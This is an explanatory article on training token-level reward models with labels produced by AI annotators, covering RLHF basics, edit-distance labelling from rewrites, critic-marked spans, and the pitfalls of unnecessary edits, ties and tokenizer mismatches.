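# Using AI models to label tokens for training fine-grained reward models

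## Why score single tokens instead of whole answers?

Developers train language models partly by scoring their answers. A second model, the reward model, usually gives each answer a single score, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Token-level reward modelling instead scores each token, the word or part of a word that a language model reads and writes as one unit. To learn to do this, the reward model needs examples of tokens labelled as good or bad. In a line of research that took shape around 2024, a stronger language model, rather than people, provides these examples.

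### The standard recipe

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the answer so far, and then samples the next token from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy, each token is an action, and the text so far is the state.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used them to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to imitate good example answers. Next they asked people which answers to the same prompt they preferred and trained a reward model on those preferences. Finally, the model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers,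 and reinforcement learning trained the model to produce answers that scored higher. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The raw material of the second stage is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. A pair names a winner but gives no scores. To get from winners to scores, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. As Rafailov and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the approach assumes that some hidden reward lies behind people's choices. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $R$ for the reward model. The probability that a person picks $y_w$ is then $\sigma(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which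 squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. If both answers get the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. The loss also contains no information about which part of an answer won or lost the comparison.

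That becomes awkward in the third stage, because there the actions are tokens, and each of them needs a reward. The standard recipe has a blunt rule for this, which Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, write out before replacing it. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the reward of token $t$ is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

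The last token collects the whole score and every other token gets zero. This is a sequence-level reward.

### One wrong word

Suppose someone asks for a fact about Mercury and the policy writes, "Mercury is the largest planet in the solar system and the closest to the Sun." The only error is "largest", which should be "smallest". Suppose also that each of the fifteen words is one token and the reward model gives the answer −1. The standard rule assigns the −1 to the last token, "Sun", even though that word is correct.

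The policy learns from the return rather than from $r_t$ alone. The return is the sum of a token's own reward and all later rewards, which are often discounted a little. Without discounting, all fifteen tokens here have a return of −1, so the update makes "Mercury" and "closest" less likely along with "largest". Working out which tokens raised or lowered the reward is called the credit assignment problem.

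The policy can still learn from such a signal. Some answers will contain "smallest" and score well. "Mercury" appears in good and bad answers alike, so the updates raising and lowering its probability roughly cancel, while "largest" keeps appearing in bad ones. But this takes many samples, especially for long answers, which have more tokens to sort through. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, attribute inefficient and unstable learning to the single final reward. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, still describes this as a widely acknowledged challenge in RLHF.

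With token rewards, "largest" gets −1 and every other word gets 0. The eleven words after the mistake have a return of zero, so the update neither rewards nor penalizes them. The three words before it still have a return of −1, because each word's return includes the rewards that come after it. Token rewards narrow the blame considerably, but limiting it to the mistake also requires some help from the training algorithm.

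### The training algorithm

Most studies of token rewards use proximal policy optimization (PPO). It comes with a second network, the value function $V$, which estimates the return to expect from an unfinished answer. PPO compares what happened with what the value function predicted, and the difference is the advantage. In its simplest form, for token $a_t$ written in state $s_t$, the advantage is

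$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. In practice PPO blends this one-step estimate with estimates that look further ahead. A positive advantage makes the token more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely.

The standard recipe uses a value function, $V$, for credit assignment. A perfect $V$ would stay steady through "Mercury is the" and drop sharply at "largest", attributing the error to the right word even though the reward arrived eleven words later. But $V$ has to learn to do this from the same last-token scores as the policy. Token-level labels provide this information directly, which should be faster and more reliable.

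Two further parts of the recipe limit how far the policy can move. PPO tracks the ratio between a token's probability under the new policy and under the old one, and it clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1. Schulman and colleagues introduced the clipping in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) because, without a constraint, maximising the objective led to excessively large updates. The other limit is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Ziegler and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), added it to keep the policy close to the model it started from, which later papers call the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Wu and colleagues apply it at every token, so each $r_t$ gains an extra term:

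$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of this penalty, the other tokens do not get exactly zero even in the standard recipe. But the penalty measures only how unusual a token is for the reference model, not whether a claim about Mercury's size is true.

### Asking people where the answer went wrong

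The obvious way to improve a vague score is to ask people for a more precise one, as Wu and colleagues did for long answers to factual questions. Annotators read each answer, written by a small language model (T5-large), alongside the Wikipedia passages it should be based on. They highlighted spans (runs of neighbouring tokens) that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, or that contained false or unverifiable facts. They recorded missing information for the answer as a whole.

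Two annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. They mostly agreed on whether a sub-sentence contained an irrelevance or similar fault (83% of sub-sentences) and on whether a sentence contained a factual error (92%), though these figures aren't corrected for chance agreement. So Wu and colleagues gave up on exact boundaries and trained one reward model to judge sub-sentences, another to judge sentences and a third to judge the completeness of the whole answer. The first two return +1 or −1, which the policy receives as a reward at the last token of each sub-sentence or sentence.

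The resulting policy made fewer errors of every type than one trained on ordinary preference pairs. Its lead in overall quality was modest. Annotators preferred its answers in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from locating the errors. The ordinary reward model matched human choices on only 57.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, while the completeness model reached 70.9% on its own, narrower comparison. Splitting one vague question into three concrete ones may have helped as much as giving the reward earlier.

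A second experiment by the same group separates the two effects better. It trained GPT-2 large to be less toxic, and both versions used an existing toxicity classifier, Perspective, as the scorer. One version scored each finished text. The other scored the text after every sentence and based the reward on the change. Sentence-level rewards brought the average worst-case toxicity (the highest of four samples) down to 0.081, against 0.130 for the single score and 0.192 for the untrained model, and toxicity fell faster during training. The test was narrow, since the texts were at most 48 tokens long and the evaluation also used Perspective. The two versions also differed in more than how the reward was divided. Wu and colleagues tuned each one separately, aiming for similar fluency, and the sentence-level version had a weaker KL penalty (a $\beta$ of 0.1 against 0.3). They found that toxicity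 falls as the penalty weakens, so the weaker penalty may explain part of the gain.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to mathematics on a much larger scale. Annotators labelled each line of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, where a neutral step is correct and reasonable but does not bring the solution closer. For most of the data, they stopped at the first negative step. The published training set holds about 800,000 of these labels on 75,000 solutions. The paper's argument for labelling steps is that it makes credit assignment easier. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so a reward model learns much more from a label that shows where the error is than from one that only marks the whole solution wrong.

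A reward model trained on these step labels was better at picking correct solutions than one trained on final answers alone. Choosing among 100 attempts at each question from recent science and mathematics exams, it found a correct solution for 72.9% of questions, compared with 63.8% for the other model. The two models had learned from quite different data, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with small models trained on identical solutions, and step labels again gave better results. They deliberately left out reinforcement learning. Their result therefore shows that finer labels can make a reward model better at assessing mathematical solutions, but not whether training against that model produces a better policy.

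### From human to AI annotators

Cao and colleagues give cost as the reason to move away from human labels of this kind, but marking errors is not much slower than comparing answers. Wu and colleagues measured about six minutes and $1.65 per example for either task. Comparing takes about as long because most of the work is reading two long answers closely enough to choose between them.

The expense comes more from having to start labelling from scratch. Almost none of the existing large preference datasets has labels on parts of an answer, and *TLCR* (2024), a study of token-level rewards, names this lack of data as one of the main obstacles. Every new task also needs its own error types and instructions, which Wu and colleagues concede takes considerable manual effort, and Cao and colleagues add that the resulting reward models rarely carry over to other tasks. In mathematics, the number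 of labels was also a problem. Lightman and colleagues could not afford to repeat their experiments with human annotators, so in the small-scale comparison their largest reward model supplied the labels, after being trained on several hundred thousand human judgements.

By then, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2023) had already used a language model to compare whole answers, in place of the people who do this in RLHF. On three text generation tasks, people liked the resulting policies about as often as policies trained on human comparisons. The method also improved a policy when the labelling model was the same size as the policy, and even when it was the same model that training started from. Lee and colleagues left it to future work whether AI feedback could also help with credit assignment inside an answer. Wu and colleagues closed their paper by asking whether a model like GPT-4 could take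 over the fine-grained labelling.

In 2024 several groups tried using AI models to produce these labels. *TLCR* derives its labels from GPT-4's rewrites of rejected answers, while Cao and colleagues ask a model such as GPT-3.5 to point out the good and bad passages. Both methods reduce the cost of labelling but add uncertainty about whether the labels are right. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats AI labels as a proxy for human ones and raises the questions of how closely they match human judgement and how their biases affect what the policy learns. The review is concerned with comparisons of whole answers. Labelling tokens adds another difficulty, because human annotators don't agree on where an error starts.

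Some researchers still use human span labels. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had human annotators, three in a pilot and four in the main study, highlight what they liked and disliked in answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and give reasons. The language model then rewrote the disliked spans one after another, and each version of the answer formed a preference pair with the next. These pairs trained the policy directly, without a token-level reward model.

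The finer feedback again took little extra time, 455 seconds per pair of answers against 419 for a plain comparison. People again disagreed about location. Their agreement on which answer was better was moderate (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but their agreement on exact spans was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had to mark every flaw, so some of this is omission rather than dispute. In human evaluation, the policy trained on stepwise rewrites reached an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on ordinary comparisons. CH-Wang and colleagues had not yet tested whether a language model could do the highlighting as well.

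### Tokens, spans and steps

Papers use "fine-grained" for quite different kinds of labels, and the Mercury sentence helps distinguish them. A label on a token applies only to that token. If a rewrite changes only "largest" to "smallest", "largest" is labeled negative and the other fourteen words are labeled neutral.

An annotator who marks passages might instead highlight "the largest planet in the solar system". Cao and colleagues copy a span's label to every token inside it, so "in" and "solar" each get −1 as well. Every token then has its own label, even though the annotator judged the phrase as a whole. Longer highlights also get larger total penalties. Seven tokens at −1 add up to −7, whereas a single −1 at the end of the phrase, which is closer to how Wu and colleagues assign rewards, stays −1 however long the phrase is. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also start with phrases, matching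 each piece of a written critique to the span it concerns.

In the neighbouring field of process reward models, labels apply to reasoning steps. A step is a line of a proof or an action such as a web search, and its label records whether it is correct or useful. *LeanPRM* (2026) reports that these labels still come mostly from human annotators or from sampled continuations, where a model finishes the solution many times from the same step and the label depends on how often it succeeds. AI models can also label steps. *PRO-Step* (2026) used the model QwQ-32B to label the steps of systems that search for information before answering, and human reviewers of 50 such runs agreed with 84% of its labels. In a separate audit, a frontier model's agreement with the labels was high on steps that gave an answer (a kappa of 0.82) but close to chance on intermediate reasoning (0.12), where the annotator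 has to decide whether a passage of thinking added anything useful.

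## How does rewriting an answer produce token labels?

*TLCR* has a language model correct an answer. A program then compares the two versions and labels the tokens that changed. This avoids having annotators decide where each fault starts and ends, which people rarely agree on.

### From a preference pair to labelled tokens

*TLCR* starts with ordinary preference pairs from a public dataset of about 112,000 human choices between answers, made with helpfulness and harmlessness in mind. It sets aside 40% of the pairs for the reward model. It then gives a January 2024 version of GPT-4 the prompt, the rejected answer and the chosen answer, and instructs it to compare the two answers, work out why people preferred the chosen one, and improve the rejected one with as few changes as possible.

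Two independently written answers differ almost everywhere, mostly for reasons unrelated to quality. Comparing the chosen and rejected answers directly would be simpler than rewriting one, but it would label many of these irrelevant differences. In an earlier project, *Beyond Imitation* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), turning a weak answer into a good reference answer took 75.69 edits on average, while turning it into ChatGPT's minimal rewrite took 39.38. A direct comparison would therefore have labelled roughly twice as many tokens.

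The prompt gives GPT-4 the chosen answer as a hint, because "good human preference" is hard to define in an instruction and the chosen answer at least shows what somebody preferred in this case. Only the rejected answer and the rewrite are labeled.

To find out what changed, *TLCR* uses the Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of additions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Call the tokens of the rejected answer $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and those of the rewrite $b_1, b_2, \dots$, and let $D(i,j)$ be the distance between the first $i$ tokens of the one and the first $j$ tokens of the other. Then $D(i,0) = i$, $D(0,j) = j$, and

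$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j) + 1 & \text{(delete } a_i\text{)} \\ D(i,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{(add } b_j\text{)} \\ D(i-1,\,j-1) + [a_i \neq b_j] & \text{(keep or replace)} \end{cases}$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two tokens differ and 0 if they match. A program fills in a table of these values from the shortest beginnings to the full texts. It then walks back through the table to see which option won at each step. That path is an alignment, which pairs up the tokens the two texts share and lists the edits between them.

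Tokens that the alignment deletes or replaces in the rejected answer are labelled negative, tokens that it adds or substitutes in the rewrite are labelled positive, and all other tokens in both texts are labelled neutral. *TLCR* trains a classifier on both labelled texts and later uses it to supply the token rewards.

### Iron where aluminum belongs

*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), which uses a closely related method, gives an example in which a user asks for the three most abundant elements in the Earth's crust. The answer lists oxygen, silicon and iron, but the third should be aluminum. Its second sentence is about oxygen and silicon, and its third is about iron. The rewrite replaces iron with aluminum in the list and changes the third sentence to be about aluminum.

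The table applies the labelling rule to the two texts, counting each word and each punctuation mark as one token.

| Rejected answer | Label | Edit | Rewrite | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon, and | neutral | keep | same | neutral |
| iron | negative | replace | aluminum | positive |
| full stop and entire second sentence | neutral | keep | same | neutral |
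| Iron | negative | replace | Aluminum | positive |
| is vital for forming many minerals and | neutral | keep | same | neutral |
| (nothing) | none | add | is significant in the crust's overall composition, found in clays and | positive |
| rocks | negative | replace | feldspars | positive |
| comma, then "contributing to the" | neutral | keep | same | neutral |
| Earth's | negative | replace | crust's | positive |
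| magnetic | negative | replace | structure | positive |
| field | negative | delete | (nothing) | none |
| and | neutral | keep | same | neutral |
| core | negative | replace | stability | positive |
| composition | negative | delete | (nothing) | none |
| full stop | neutral | keep | same | neutral |

The edit distance is 20, made up of six replacements, two deletions and twelve additions. Eight of the 55 tokens in the rejected answer are labeled negative, and 18 of the 65 tokens in the rewrite are labeled positive.

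The first replacement works exactly as intended. The answer made one factual mistake, and "iron" gets the blame.

The third sentence is harder to label. Iron does occur in many minerals and rocks and contribute to the Earth's core and magnetic field. The sentence is wrong only as part of an answer to this question, because iron isn't one of the top three elements. But it follows naturally from the first sentence, which already named iron. It would be stranger to list iron and then explain the importance of aluminum.

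This matters because a token-level reward model scores each token given the text before it. The label on the second "Iron" trains the model to penalise the word in a context where iron is already the topic. The positive label on "Aluminum" applies to a different context, where the list was right. The pair doesn't show what a good third sentence would look like after the mistake in the first.

Whether the seven negative labels in the third sentence are errors depends on what a negative label means. If it marks the tokens that caused the fault, only the first "iron" should have one. If it marks tokens that a good answer would not contain, most of the seven labels are correct, although the one on "rocks" is doubtful because aluminum occurs in rocks too. The human annotators in the mathematics study by Lightman and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by stopping at the first wrong step. A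 rewrite can't stop there, because correcting one error forces other changes to keep the whole answer coherent.

In *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use examples from Claude 2 to train a rewriter that first locates the earliest wrong step, the one "which would mislead the following steps", and then rewrites from there. This records where the error began, but the rewriter still changes the later steps.

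The example also contains an error that the labels miss. The second sentence calls silicon the most common mineral group, but silicon is an element, and the mineral group is the silicates. The same sentence has two spelling mistakes. The rewrite changes none of this, so every token involved is labeled neutral. The neutral label therefore covers both correct tokens and errors that the annotator model failed to correct.

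### What the annotator model gets to see

Xu and colleagues gave Claude 2 only the question and the rejected answer. In a short prompt, they asked it to make the response more helpful with minimal changes and to keep most of it as it is. They left out the chosen answer so that their method would use no more data than the standard recipe they compared it with. They acknowledge that the method assumes every edit improves the answer.

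Whether the rewriting model sees the chosen answer changes whose preferences end up in the labels. When Claude 2 rewrites an answer without seeing the chosen one, human judgement only determines which of the two answers gets edited, and the labels otherwise depend on what Claude 2 treats as an improvement. Showing GPT-4 the chosen answer gives it some evidence of what a person wanted, though it must still infer the reason.

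A chosen answer can also be wrong. In the question about the Earth's crust, the competing answer lists oxygen, silicon and calcium, which is also incorrect. If people had preferred that answer, perhaps because it gave a percentage for oxygen, an annotator model that copied from it would have replaced "iron" with "calcium", and a false statement would have received a positive label. *TLCR* acknowledges that the ambiguity of human preference leaves a bias in its trained classifier.

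FIGA, the method in *Beyond Imitation*, came before both and gave the annotator model more guidance. Guo and colleagues had a small model, Alpaca-7B, answer questions that already had reference answers. They scored both answers to each question with an off-the-shelf reward model and kept 17,333 cases where Alpaca's answer scored badly and the reference scored well. ChatGPT then picked the main fault of each weak answer from four options: inaccuracy, missing detail, poor structure, or something else such as harmful content.

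Each fault had its own rewriting prompt. For inaccuracy, ChatGPT had to replace the wrong content with the corresponding content from the reference and keep the original structure. For missing detail, it could add only material that appeared in one of the two answers. The prompts for inaccuracy, detail and structure all included an explicit instruction to keep the edit distance low. Guo and colleagues put the total cost of the ChatGPT calls at $21.45, or about an eighth of a cent per example, a tiny fraction of what Wu and colleagues paid for human labels.

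FIGA also offers some evidence on the assumption that edits improve an answer. The average score from the off-the-shelf reward model rose from −1.07 for the original answers to 1.78 for the rewrites, compared with 3.94 for the references. By that measure, ChatGPT closed a little over half the gap with about half the edits. But unlike Claude 2, ChatGPT had a good answer to copy from, and an average is weak evidence of whether each individual edit helped.

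Guo and colleagues did not train a reward model on the edits. They used them as weights in supervised fine-tuning, the imitation stage of the standard recipe. Write $\tilde{y}$ for the rewrite, $\hat{y}$ for the original answer and $x$ for the prompt. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \tilde{r}_t \log \pi(\tilde{y}_t \mid \tilde{y}_{<t}, x) + \sum_t \hat{r}_t \log \pi(\hat{y}_t \mid \hat{y}_{<t}, x)$$

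The weight $\tilde{r}_t$ is 1 for tokens the rewrite added or substituted, $\hat{r}_t$ is 0.5 for tokens it deleted or replaced, and both are 0 for all other tokens. Minimising the loss makes the new tokens more likely and the old ones less likely. Training this way takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but the policy learns only from the answers in the dataset, whereas a reward model can also score answers the policy writes later.

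Alpaca averaged 31.7 across seven tests before FIGA training and 34.9 after it. When Guo and colleagues skipped the rewriting and trained Alpaca on the reference answers instead, the average was 31.1, which supports the case for rewriting.

The full method penalises only those removed tokens to which the policy had given a probability above about 55%. Penalising every removed token brought the average down to 28.1, well below the untrained model. Guo and colleagues introduced the filter because training on negative examples tends to be unstable, so the drop doesn't prove that the extra labels were wrong. It does mean that an unfiltered list of removed tokens was a poor guide to what this policy should stop writing.

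### Missing content and unnecessary edits

When an answer is bad because it leaves something out, the rewrite adds the missing material, and the added tokens are labeled positive. The original has no tokens in that place to label negative. The marker that ended the original too early is the closest thing to a wrong token, but it stays neutral because the rewrite ends with the same marker.

A rewrite can add far more words than it removes. In one example from Xu and colleagues, Claude 2 expands an 89-word explanation of machine learning to 138 words, including a new closing sentence. The only original words it removes are "and", "the" and "data". If the original's fault was that it explained too little, the negative labels fall on three harmless words.

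Omissions are also common. Three people who checked 20 of Alpaca's answers for Guo and colleagues found missing detail in 35% and inaccuracies in 20%. A reward model can still learn to favor such details from the positive labels, but an answer that omits them only misses the reward and is never penalized. Edit labels have no equivalent of the completeness model that Wu and colleagues trained.

The opposite problem is an unnecessary edit. In an answer about generative adversarial networks, where one model produces data and a second model judges whether the data are real or fake, Claude 2 changed "fake" to "artificially generated". Xu and colleagues present this as removing a word that might raise safety concerns, but "fake" is accurate and standard here. Under the labelling rule, "fake" gets the same negative label as "iron".

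The best measurements of unnecessary edits come from grammar correction, where human references show which changes a sentence needed. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) attributes these edits to how language models are trained. Models learn to produce probable text and then to follow instructions flexibly, and both make them more likely to rewrite for fluency when the task is only to fix clear errors.

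Newer models still rewrite well-formed text when simply asked to correct errors. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, observed this in tests of seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Instructing the models to make minimal edits raised precision (the share of edits that were real corrections) but lowered recall (the share of errors corrected) by 6 to 22 points.

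The trade-off between precision and recall is awkward for token labels, because low precision puts negative labels on tokens that have nothing wrong with them and low recall leaves faulty tokens neutral. Better prompts can reduce these errors considerably. With a carefully refined prompt and several sentences per request, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 0.4 points of the best single model trained specifically for grammar correction, on a score that weights precision more heavily than recall. However, grammar has fairly firm rules that a prompt can list, while no such list exists for what makes an answer helpful.

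Code offers a stricter test, because researchers can plant a bug and know exactly which change would fix it. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted bugs in 400 short Python functions and asked models to repair them. Among repairs that worked, the models' edits exceeded the known fix by an average of 19.5% of the function's tokens. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced this excess to 13.1%.

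There may be more than one way to fix a bug, so a large repair isn't necessarily a bad one. Zhu and colleagues therefore also audited 100 of the largest working repairs. Of the repairs they could classify, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits and the rest were valid alternatives.

Requesting several rewrites and keeping only the edits that recur may reduce unnecessary edits. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) sampled eight corrections of each sentence from the same model and kept the edits that appeared in a minimum number of them. On web text with few errors, the precision of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 19.8% to 37.9%, while recall fell from 61.5% to 33.1%.

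They tested this only on grammar correction. For the answer about the Earth's crust, a vote would probably keep the change from iron to aluminum and discard the clause about clays and feldspars, because eight rewrites are unlikely to all add it. The vote would also discard a necessary correction if each rewrite phrased it differently. It would keep a preference of the annotator model that appears in every rewrite, such as avoiding the word "fake".

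### Ties and tokenizers

Even with a perfect rewrite, the comparison can be ambiguous because two texts often have several alignments of the same length. In the aluminum example, the original has "minerals and rocks" followed by a comma, while the corresponding passage in the rewrite has two "and"s and two commas. An alignment can match the original "and" to either one, and the original comma to either comma. Different alignments of length 20 therefore produce three different sets of positive labels.

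Ambiguity about which tokens were edited matters little for a comma, but it can be serious when an answer repeats itself. *TLCR* includes an answer that lists the first ten prime numbers correctly and then repeats the same sentence three more times. If a rewrite keeps one copy, deleting the first three takes as many edits as deleting the last three, so the edit distance alone cannot determine which copies were superfluous. The labels then depend on the software's tie-breaking rule, which could penalise the first copy and spare a repetition. In this example, the trained classifier correctly scored the first copy favourably and the later ones unfavourably.

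Models split text into tokens differently, which can also complicate labeling. *TLCR* uses GPT-4 to rewrite answers and trains a classifier built on Llama-2-7B on the resulting labels. Since GPT-4 returns plain text, a program can split the original and rewritten answers with Llama's tokenizer before aligning them, so GPT-4's tokens don't matter. If the program aligns whole words or another model's tokens instead, it has to transfer each label to Llama's tokens afterwards, and the boundaries may not match.

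The choice of tokenizer still affects how much text a label covers. In another example from the paper, an answer states that Grant F. Reid has been chief executive of Mars, the confectionery company, since 2008. Reid took over in 2014, and the trained classifier penalises only the "08". Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, so correcting the year keeps the first two tokens and replaces the last two. GPT-4's tokenizer splits 2008 into "200" and "8", so the same correction would replace both tokens and put a negative label on the entire year.

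## How does an AI model mark good and bad passages directly?

An annotator model can also quote the good or bad parts of an answer. A program then finds the quotes in the answer and labels their tokens. The annotator has to decide where each fault begins and ends, but it doesn't have to write a better version.

### A critic that reads every answer during training

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) present the final version of RELC, which they first circulated as DRLC, in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*. They call the annotator model a critic. It is a separate language model, either GPT-3.5 or the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, rather than the PPO value function that many researchers call a critic.

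The critic's prompt describes the task and what counts as good or bad, gives three worked examples, and then presents the policy's answer, optionally with its overall score. The critic replies with a list of spans, or with "None identified". Tokens in positive spans get +1, tokens in negative spans get −1, and the rest get 0.

The paper illustrates this with a sentence from a film review that received an overall score of −2: "The move boasts breathtaking visuals, but the story falls flat." ("Move" is a typo for "movie".) The critic lists "breathtaking visuals" as positive and "story falls flat" as negative, which gives these rewards:

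| | The | move | boasts | breathtaking | visuals | , | but | the | story | falls | flat | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Overall score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Training uses a weighted sum of the two rows.

Cao and colleagues wrote a different prompt for each of their three tasks, and they asked the critic for good spans only in the positive sentiment task. They asked it for toxic spans in the toxicity reduction task and for flaws in the summarization task, so in those two tasks the critic can penalize passages but not reward them.

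The summarization prompt is also the only one that includes the overall score, along with an instruction to mark fewer segments when that score is high. This is meant to keep the critic's labels in line with the overall score, which remains the real objective. It also makes the labels somewhat less independent of the score, since a critic given a low score may mark passages it would otherwise have left alone. The prompt describes the score as overlap with a human-written summary, although it is actually a reward model's prediction of human preference.

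All three prompts specify short spans, but the worked examples do more to define what a span should contain. In one toxicity example, a speaker wonders why women study physics, and the toxic spans are "even bother with" and "just not cut out for it". Neither includes "women", the word that makes this remark about aptitude prejudiced. In another, a taxi driver yells a death threat, and the marked spans include both "kill you!" and "yelling", though "yelling" only describes how he spoke.

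The summarization example has an even stranger label. In the post, a Reddit user asks people who transferred between universities why they switched. The example marks "why did you decide to switch?" in the summary as irrelevant, even though this is the post's main question. A critic that follows such examples closely will repeat their mistakes.

RELC needs no token-level reward model, because the critic reads each answer as the policy produces it, so the labels always apply to what the policy currently writes. But every training run needs new labels, and waiting for an outside model to reply can slow training, as Cao and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier version of the paper. They also noted that the critic can't be too small. Since it stays fixed while the policy improves, they expect its task to get harder over time.

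### Writing a critique before choosing the spans

*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) collects the labels before reinforcement learning starts. GPT-4o first reasons through an answer's strengths and weaknesses, then writes a one-paragraph critique and lists good and poor spans. Each span should be an exact quotation that the critique supports, and unlisted text counts as neutral. A smaller model then learns to write the same kind of critiques and lists, and serves as the reward model.

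GPT-4o's prompt depends on the task. For summaries of Reddit posts, the prompt includes the original post and allows at most two good and two poor spans. For code, it includes the test results and, if the program failed, the failing test and the error message. GPT-4o can then look for the lines that caused a known failure, which is easier than judging the program from its code alone.

The answer about the Earth's crust shows how a critique becomes token rewards. Its first sentence is "The three most abundant elements are oxygen, silicon, and iron." Suppose GPT-4o writes that the first two elements are correct but the third should be aluminum. It lists "oxygen, silicon" as a good span and "iron" as a poor one. A program searches the sentence for both quotations and finds them at characters 38–52 and 59–62. It then splits the text with the policy's tokenizer and gives +1 or −1 to the tokens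 at those positions. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the result is:

| | The three most abundant elements are | oxygen | , | silicon | , | and | iron | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 each | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first comma gets +1 only because it falls inside a quotation. The word "aluminum" appears in the critique but not in the row of rewards.

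The critique appears to matter even though the rewards don't use its words. Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure without the reasoning or the critique. On programming tests, the resulting policy solved 59.2% of problems on average, compared with 66.1% for the full method and 62.5% for ordinary PPO, which uses a single score per answer. The experiment doesn't show whether GPT-4o chose worse spans, because the reward model was also trained without the critiques.

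### Scoring words instead of tokens

Search engines sometimes use a language model to predict what a user will search for next. Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a policy for this task in *Token-level Proximal Policy Optimization for Query Generation*. LLaMA 3 70B reads a user's search history and the predicted queries, then scores each word as relevant or irrelevant and also scores the queries as a whole. Its prompt includes an instruction not to explain the scores.

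LLaMA 3 scores whole words instead of tokens because tokenizers split words differently. One might split "relevant" into "re" and "levant", while another splits it into "relev" and "ant". Scores for the first pair of tokens would be useless for a policy that uses the second. A program can copy a whole word's score to whichever tokens the policy uses, so the same labels can train reward models for several policies.

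However, copying the score means that a word with more tokens contributes more total reward, as with long spans. The first token also receives credit for the whole word, even though the policy could still finish the word differently. For example, after writing "re", it could go on to write "refund".

Under this scheme, LLaMA 3 scores every word and skips only separators such as commas. In the query "running shoes for flat feet", it must label "for" as relevant or irrelevant to the user, although the distinction hardly makes sense for that word.

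### Matching quotations to the answer

A program can label a quoted passage only if it can find the quotation in the text. Language models sometimes paraphrase when they should copy, or correct a mistake without being asked. If a critic quoted "The movie boasts breathtaking visuals" from the film review, the program would find no match, because the review has "move" instead of "movie".

Wang and colleagues found no match for 0.9% of spans in code, 1.3% in summaries and 2.5% in answers to open-ended questions. They removed these spans or had the answers annotated again. Removing a span leaves its tokens neutral, which is fairly safe because the policy loses some training signal but isn't trained on a wrong label. The low rates show that GPT-4o copies text reliably, but they don't measure whether it chose the right text to copy.

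Token boundaries can also cause labelling errors. Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word itself, which would make the token for "iron" in the example start at character 58, one character before the quotation. A program that labelled only tokens wholly inside a quotation would miss "iron" and the first word of most other spans. The program therefore has to ignore leading spaces when it compares positions. If a token still straddles the edge of a span, Wang and colleagues give it a reward of zero.

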